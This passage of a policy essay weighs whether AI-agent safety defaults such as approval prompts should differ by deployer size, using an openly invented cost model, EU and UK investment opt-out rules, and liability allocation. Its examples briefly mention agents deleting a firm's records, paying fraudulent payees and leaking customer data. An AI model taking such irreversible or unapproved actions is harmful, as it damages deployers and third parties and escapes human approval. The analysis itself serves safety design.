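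That guidance is voluntary, and two of the officials who led the work left CISA in April 2025, but the agency has kept publishing advice for software makers. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The trade publication MeriTalk says it is meant for developers, vendors and operators. The law firm Reed Smith notes that it focuses on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own tools and permissions. An enterprise is much more likely to run such a system than a small firm such as a bakery.

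The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends more precautions for organisations that deploy agents. They should limit what each agent can access, decide which steps need a person's approval, and test the agent before relying on it. This framework is voluntary too, although organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. A small firm with no IT specialist probably won't read it, and will have these protections only if the agent's vendor has already set them up.

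## Whether safety defaults should depend on who deploys the agent

A bank with its own security staff may need different default settings from a bakery. The seller can give both the same defaults or try to distinguish between them and set defaults for each.

### Four ways to set the defaults

The simplest design is one strict default for everyone. Every agent asks for approval before it pays a new payee, deletes files or sends personal data outside the organisation. A customer who wants fewer approval requests has to take a deliberate step, such as typing the name of the action that will no longer need approval. CISA's 2023 guidance for software manufacturers came close to proposing this design.

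A seller could instead set defaults by type of deployer, with strict settings for individuals and small firms and loose ones for enterprises. Part of the market already works this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that consumer agents come with built-in guardrails against harmful actions, while platforms for building agents leave the guardrails to the customer. But within a single product, sellers sometimes set stricter defaults for enterprises than for individuals, as OpenAI does with Google Drive actions in ChatGPT.

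Defaults could also depend on what the agent can do, regardless of who deploys it. Reading a calendar would need no approval, but moving money, deleting records or sharing personal data would. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends different permission rules for low-stakes and high-stakes work, and limiting an agent to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for permission systems for actions that carry material cost or risk. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which covers small and medium-sized companies, recommends lists of permitted tools, approval thresholds and tighter controls once an agent moves from drafting to acting. Under such defaults, a bakery owner who used an agent only to draft replies would rarely have to approve anything until the agent was given access to the bank account.

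In the fourth design, everyone starts with strict settings and can earn looser ones by showing that they have another control that does the same job. The bakery might let its agent delete files without asking once the owner has successfully restored a backup. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests that an agent should keep its access rights only while it meets certain measures of trust, but that condition depends on the agent's record rather than on the deployer's preparations, such as a tested backup.

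The test must require deployers to restore their data without using the storage volume that holds the database. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its database, so Crane could truthfully have ticked a box marked "I have backups". A trial restore from outside that volume would have recovered only a three-month-old copy, and Crane would have learned of the problem in time to fix it. A backup also can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, so passing this test should loosen only the settings for deletion.

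### The case for stricter defaults for small deployers

Security has fixed costs, such as the $20,000 control in the earlier example, so a small firm needs a control that somebody else has already built.

An enterprise also has more people. It can require two employees to approve any large payment, while the bakery may have only its owner. Software could act as the second reviewer, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that one AI agent checking another gives weaker security than two separate people. (It may still be better than one tired person, as it was in Anthropic's experiment.)

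Small firms also have smaller reserves, so the same wrong payment hurts them more. They are also less able to find out how risky a looser setting is. According to the *AI Agent Index*, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. An enterprise can run its own trials before it switches off a protection, while the bakery's owner would mostly have to guess.

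These are good reasons to give small deployers strict defaults, but they don't show that enterprises should get loose ones. An enterprise that dislikes a strict default can change it. A separate default for enterprises would make sense only if changing the setting took a lot of work, or if the seller were very good at recognising which customers are enterprises.

### Why size is a poor guide

A firm's size is a weak predictor of its skill. Security scores don't rise steadily with revenue, and the Office of Financial Research notes that the robustness of firms' recovery technology and the sophistication of their monitoring systems don't increase with size. Knights of Old had 750 employees and couldn't recover its accounting files, though a two-person security consultancy probably could have.

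Even a company with skilled staff may not have them watching a particular agent. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) said deployers struggle to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions.

Size is also a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do. A bookkeeper who works alone may give an agent 300 clients' tax records, while a company with 5,000 employees may use one only to book meeting rooms. A rule that sets stricter defaults for small deployers would rightly restrict the bookkeeper's agent, but it would also restrict a bakery's agent that only drafts birthday messages.

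One reply is that a default only has to be a sensible starting point. If the security consultancy gets strict settings by mistake, it can loosen them in a few minutes, but a large, unskilled company that gets loose settings by mistake may never notice. This is a reasonable defence of using size to decide who gets extra protection, but a much weaker one of using it to take protection away.

Sellers may also misjudge a customer's size. A small firm might claim to be an enterprise if it has heard that enterprises see fewer approval screens. Sellers probably often mistake employees for individual customers too, since many employees use AI at work through personal accounts. Sellers could check company registers or count user accounts, but a large company may well start with three users, and every check adds cost and delay.

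Strict defaults could also put small firms at a disadvantage. If a supermarket's agent reorders stock at 2 a.m. while a bakery's agent waits for the owner to wake up and approve the order, the supermarket may get the last of the cheap flour. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems, as well as five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails. The bakery would then have to choose between frequent interruptions and relying on guardrails it can't inspect.

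Better-designed defaults would remove much of this disadvantage. The bakery's agent could reorder from known suppliers up to £500 overnight and ask only about new payees or larger sums. The owner could also opt out. But if a seller withholds a feature from small customers altogether, they cannot opt out, and the objection still applies. Such a ban needs a stronger justification than a default does.

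Defaults based on the type of deployer are harder to defend when an agent can harm third parties. A customer with a nut allergy is in as much danger from a supermarket's agent as from a bakery's, and the supermarket has far more customers. Defenders of these defaults can reply that victims can sue an enterprise and expect it to pay, so it has good reason to build its own controls. But this incentive depends on victims finding out what happened, and someone whose data leaked may never trace the leak to an agent. It makes more sense to base settings that protect third parties on what the agent can do than on who deploys it.

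### An invented market with 1,000 customers

Suppose a seller's customers are 600 individuals, 390 small firms and 10 enterprises. These counts are invented, as are the dollar figures below, which come from the earlier example. After costs, the standard confirmation screen is worth $9 a year to an individual and $3,498 to a small firm. An enterprise does about $80,000 a year better with its own control, so it will switch the standard screen off.

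If all 600 individuals and 390 small firms keep a strict default, they gain $1,369,620 a year (600 × $9 + 390 × $3,498), nearly all of which goes to the small firms. If the seller ships loose settings instead and only 10% of these customers turn the protection on, they miss out on 90% of that gain, or about $1.23 million a year.

If opting out of the strict default takes each of the ten enterprises $1,000 of staff time, they spend $10,000 in total. That is far less than $1.23 million, so a single strict default for everyone is much better than a single loose one.

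Type-based defaults would save the enterprises that $10,000. But when the seller mistakes a small firm for an enterprise, the firm starts with loose settings and has only a 10% chance of tightening them, so each mistake costs an average of $3,148 (90% × $3,498). Four such mistakes would cost about $12,600, more than the design saves. The break-even point is 3.2 firms, or about 0.8% of the 390.

That percentage depends on how expensive it is to opt out and on how many small firms would carelessly opt out of a strict default to get rid of the screens, even though they would be better off keeping them. The table shows what share of small firms the seller can mistake for enterprises before type-based defaults do worse than one strict default. It assumes that correctly classified small firms opt out equally often under both designs.

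| Cost for an enterprise to opt out | No careless opt-outs | 30% opt out carelessly | 60% opt out carelessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| $10,000 | 8% | 12% | 24% |

The tolerable error rises from left to right because misclassification doesn't hurt a firm that would have opted out anyway, and from top to bottom because enterprises benefit more from being spared a more expensive procedure. Type-based defaults have almost no room for error if a seller's opt-out takes a few minutes, but they could well be better if it takes months of legal review.

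Careless opt-outs matter more than any of this. Every 1% of small firms that opt out carelessly costs the group $13,642 a year, more than the ten enterprises spend on opting out. If 60% do, the loss is about $819,000 a year. The rate could plausibly be low or high. Nearly all of Microsoft's free customers kept its security defaults, but most Claude Code users had turned off at least some permission prompts.

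The seller therefore shouldn't make opting out too easy. Cutting the cost from $1,000 to $100 would save the enterprises $9,000, but if the easier procedure led three more small firms to opt out carelessly, the resulting loss would be $10,494.

A seller could combine type-based defaults with a rule that small firms can't opt out. If 10% of small firms would otherwise have opted out carelessly, this version would be better as long as the seller misclassified fewer than about 12% of them. But it would also stop small firms from opting out when they had a good reason, such as a firm that makes hundreds of small payments a day and loses more than $4,000 a year to the confirmations.

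All of these results depend on the assumption that the confirmation screen cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.2%. If it cut the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save the small firm $500 a year and cost $502, so the loose default would be better. Nobody has measured the real reduction. The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, and counting it would favour stricter settings for everybody, including enterprises.

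### What happened when investors could opt out

Investment law has for years based protection on the type of client. Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council (2014), usually called MiFID II, sets the EU's rules for firms that sell or manage investments. It gives retail clients more protection than professional clients, who are expected to make their own decisions and assess the risks.

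Banks, insurers and pension funds automatically count as professionals. So does any company that meets two of three minimums: a balance sheet of €20 million, turnover of €40 million and own funds of €2 million. A chain of bakeries could qualify without ever having bought a share. The investment firm must tell the company that it can ask for more protection, but the directive makes the client responsible for asking.

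A retail client can also ask to be treated as a professional client. The investment firm must assess whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and the client must pass at least two of three tests. The EU has agreed to change these tests. *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters, describes the new versions, as does Regulation Tomorrow's *Retail investment strategy*, which quotes the Council of the EU.

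| | Current test | Agreed new test |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | An average of 10 sizeable transactions a quarter for a year | 15 significant transactions in three years, 30 in the past year, or 10 of more than €30,000 in unlisted companies in five years |
| Portfolio | More than €500,000 | More than €250,000 on average over three years |
| Experience | At least a year in a relevant professional job in finance | Relevant experience outside finance, training and education can also count |

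The current tests still apply. In August, the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) projected that the final votes would take place in the last quarter of 2026 and that the new rules would apply from about July 2029.

The opt-out procedure is deliberately slow. The client must ask in writing, the firm must warn them clearly in writing about the protections they may lose, and the client must then confirm, in a document separate from the contract, that they understand the consequences. A request can cover a single type of transaction. For a small company, the firm assesses the person authorised to trade, so a small company with an expert in charge can qualify. An agent seller could also assess the person in charge and allow opt-outs for single types of transaction. The bakery's owner, after answering some questions about payment fraud, might loosen the settings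 for payments to known suppliers but not to new payees.

Investment firms have often got round the procedure. *Client categorisation and conflicts of interest* (2025), a consultation by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on rules derived from the same directive, says that some firms accepted clients' word that they qualified. Others offered clients incentives to "opt up" to what the firms presented as a higher status. The three tests didn't prevent this, because some firms treated passing them as sufficient and barely assessed the client's knowledge.

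The tests also kept out some people who knew what they were doing. Firms told the FCA that many experienced investors make a few large investments instead of trading ten times a quarter. The FCA has proposed dropping the numerical tests and relying on a fuller assessment of the client, with a separate route for people who have at least £10 million to invest. It would ban any attempt to pressure clients into opting out or reward them for it. In *CP25/36 explained*, IQ-EQ expected the final rules toward the end of 2026.

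Many of the complaints concern contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on whether the price of a share or other asset will rise or fall. Retail clients have limits on *leverage* (the size of their bet relative to their own money) and can't lose more than their stake. The FCA says these and similar protections cover nearly 400,000 people a year and are worth between £267 million and £451 million. The figures come from the policy document that introduced the UK restrictions, so they are probably forecasts rather than measurements.

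Brokers have a reason to want clients to give up these protections. The EU's securities regulator noted that some brokers were advertising professional status to retail clients (ESMA, 2019). It treated even a comparison of the leverage available to retail and professional clients as an improper incentive. By that standard, a company selling AI agents couldn't put "fewer interruptions" next to the button that turns off approvals.

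Strict rules can also drive people elsewhere. According to Euromoney, Poland's regulator created a middle category of "experienced" clients with higher leverage limits, after surveys indicated that many Polish clients had opened accounts with brokers outside the EU. People who find a commercial agent too restrictive could likewise switch to a riskier free one such as OpenClaw, and a middle setting might keep some of them from switching.

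The FCA doesn't estimate how many clients firms have misclassified, so there is no real error rate to compare with the 0.8% in the invented market. It estimates that about 54,000 people and organisations have opted up, and that its changes would cost firms a one-off £32.3 million, mostly for reviewing existing clients. That is about £600 per client. At that price, an enterprise could afford a serious check of whether it should opt out, but the check would cost a large part of what the bakery might pay for its agent in a year.

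In October 2025, a note in the Council of the EU's negotiations on the *Retail Investment Strategy* (2025) described a different balance, with less paperwork for sophisticated clients and no opt-out for less knowledgeable ones. This resembles the type-based design in which small firms can't opt out, except that it sorts clients by knowledge. A seller of AI agents would find a customer's knowledge much harder to observe than the size of their bill.

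### Whether the deployer should pay after loosening a default

It seems fair for a customer who turns off a protection to pay if something then goes wrong. An enterprise that gains $80,000 a year by replacing the confirmation screen with its own control has little reason to complain about paying if that control fails. The threat of having to pay might also make the bakery's owner hesitate before clicking "don't ask again".

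Such a rule changes very little under today's contracts, because liability caps leave the deployer with nearly all of the loss whether or not it left the confirmation on. The rule would reward deployers for leaving the confirmation on only if the seller covered losses that happened while it was on.

That gives the seller a bad incentive. In the earlier example, covering the small firm costs the seller an average of $1,000 a year while the default is on. If opting out shifts the whole loss to the firm, the seller saves that $1,000 and the firm faces an average loss of $5,000. The seller would then profit from persuading small customers to opt out, much as brokers profit from clients who opt up.

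A narrower rule avoids this by making the deployer pay only for failures that the default would have prevented, while the seller still pays for the rest. Loosening the setting raises the firm's yearly chance of failure from 0.2% to 1%, so the default would have prevented four in five failures on average. The firm would bear an extra $4,000 a year, and the seller would bear $1,000 whether or not the firm loosened the setting, so the seller would gain almost nothing by encouraging customers to opt out.

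The narrower rule could be hard to apply to a single case. If the bakery turned off confirmations for new payees and the agent then deleted its accounts, the opt-out would be irrelevant. Yao's framework would give the same result because it treats each stage of an interaction separately. But if the agent paid a fraudulent new payee, somebody would have to decide whether the owner would have spotted the fraud on the confirmation screen, and people approve most of the requests they see. A court could split the loss 80:20 based on average failure rates, but only if the seller published them.

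The customer's consent also has to be informed. Burness Paull's *Client categorisation* discusses *Linear Investments v Financial Ombudsman Service*, a British case about an investor who had opted up to professional client status. The firm's check was inadequate because it hadn't probed the investor's tick-box answers, even though his written explanation mentioned only "blue chip stocks". Courts could treat an agent seller's opt-out screen the same way. If an owner never saw an estimate of the added risk, a click shouldn't be enough to shift a $500,000 loss onto them.

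In a larger company, the employee who loosens an agent's safety settings may not bear the resulting loss. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) includes a template notice for employees whose computers are running an AI agent. An earlier version told them they were responsible for anything the agent did. The final version leaves this out because it may misstate the law in some countries. In France, for instance, employees have limited liability to their employer, and the employer is liable to third parties for what its employees do. If a clerk in accounts clicks "always allow", the company will probably bear any loss without having decided to take the risk. Enterprises can prevent this by letting only administrators loosen the settings.

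No agreement between the seller and the deployer should reduce what a third party can recover. The small firm with $300,000 in assets could cover at most 15% of the $2 million in harm its agent causes by leaking customers' records. If the firm's opt-out released the seller from liability, the customers would bear the rest of the loss because of a setting they did not know about.

The opt-out could instead affect only how the seller and the deployer divide the damages. The customers could claim the full $2 million from a seller that shared the blame, and the seller could then try to recover the firm's share. Since the firm couldn't pay most of that share, the seller would have good reason to ask for proof of insurance before letting anyone loosen a setting that protects outsiders. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can exclude people who ought to take part, but this is less of a concern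 here because a firm that couldn't get insurance could still use the agent as long as it kept the confirmations on.
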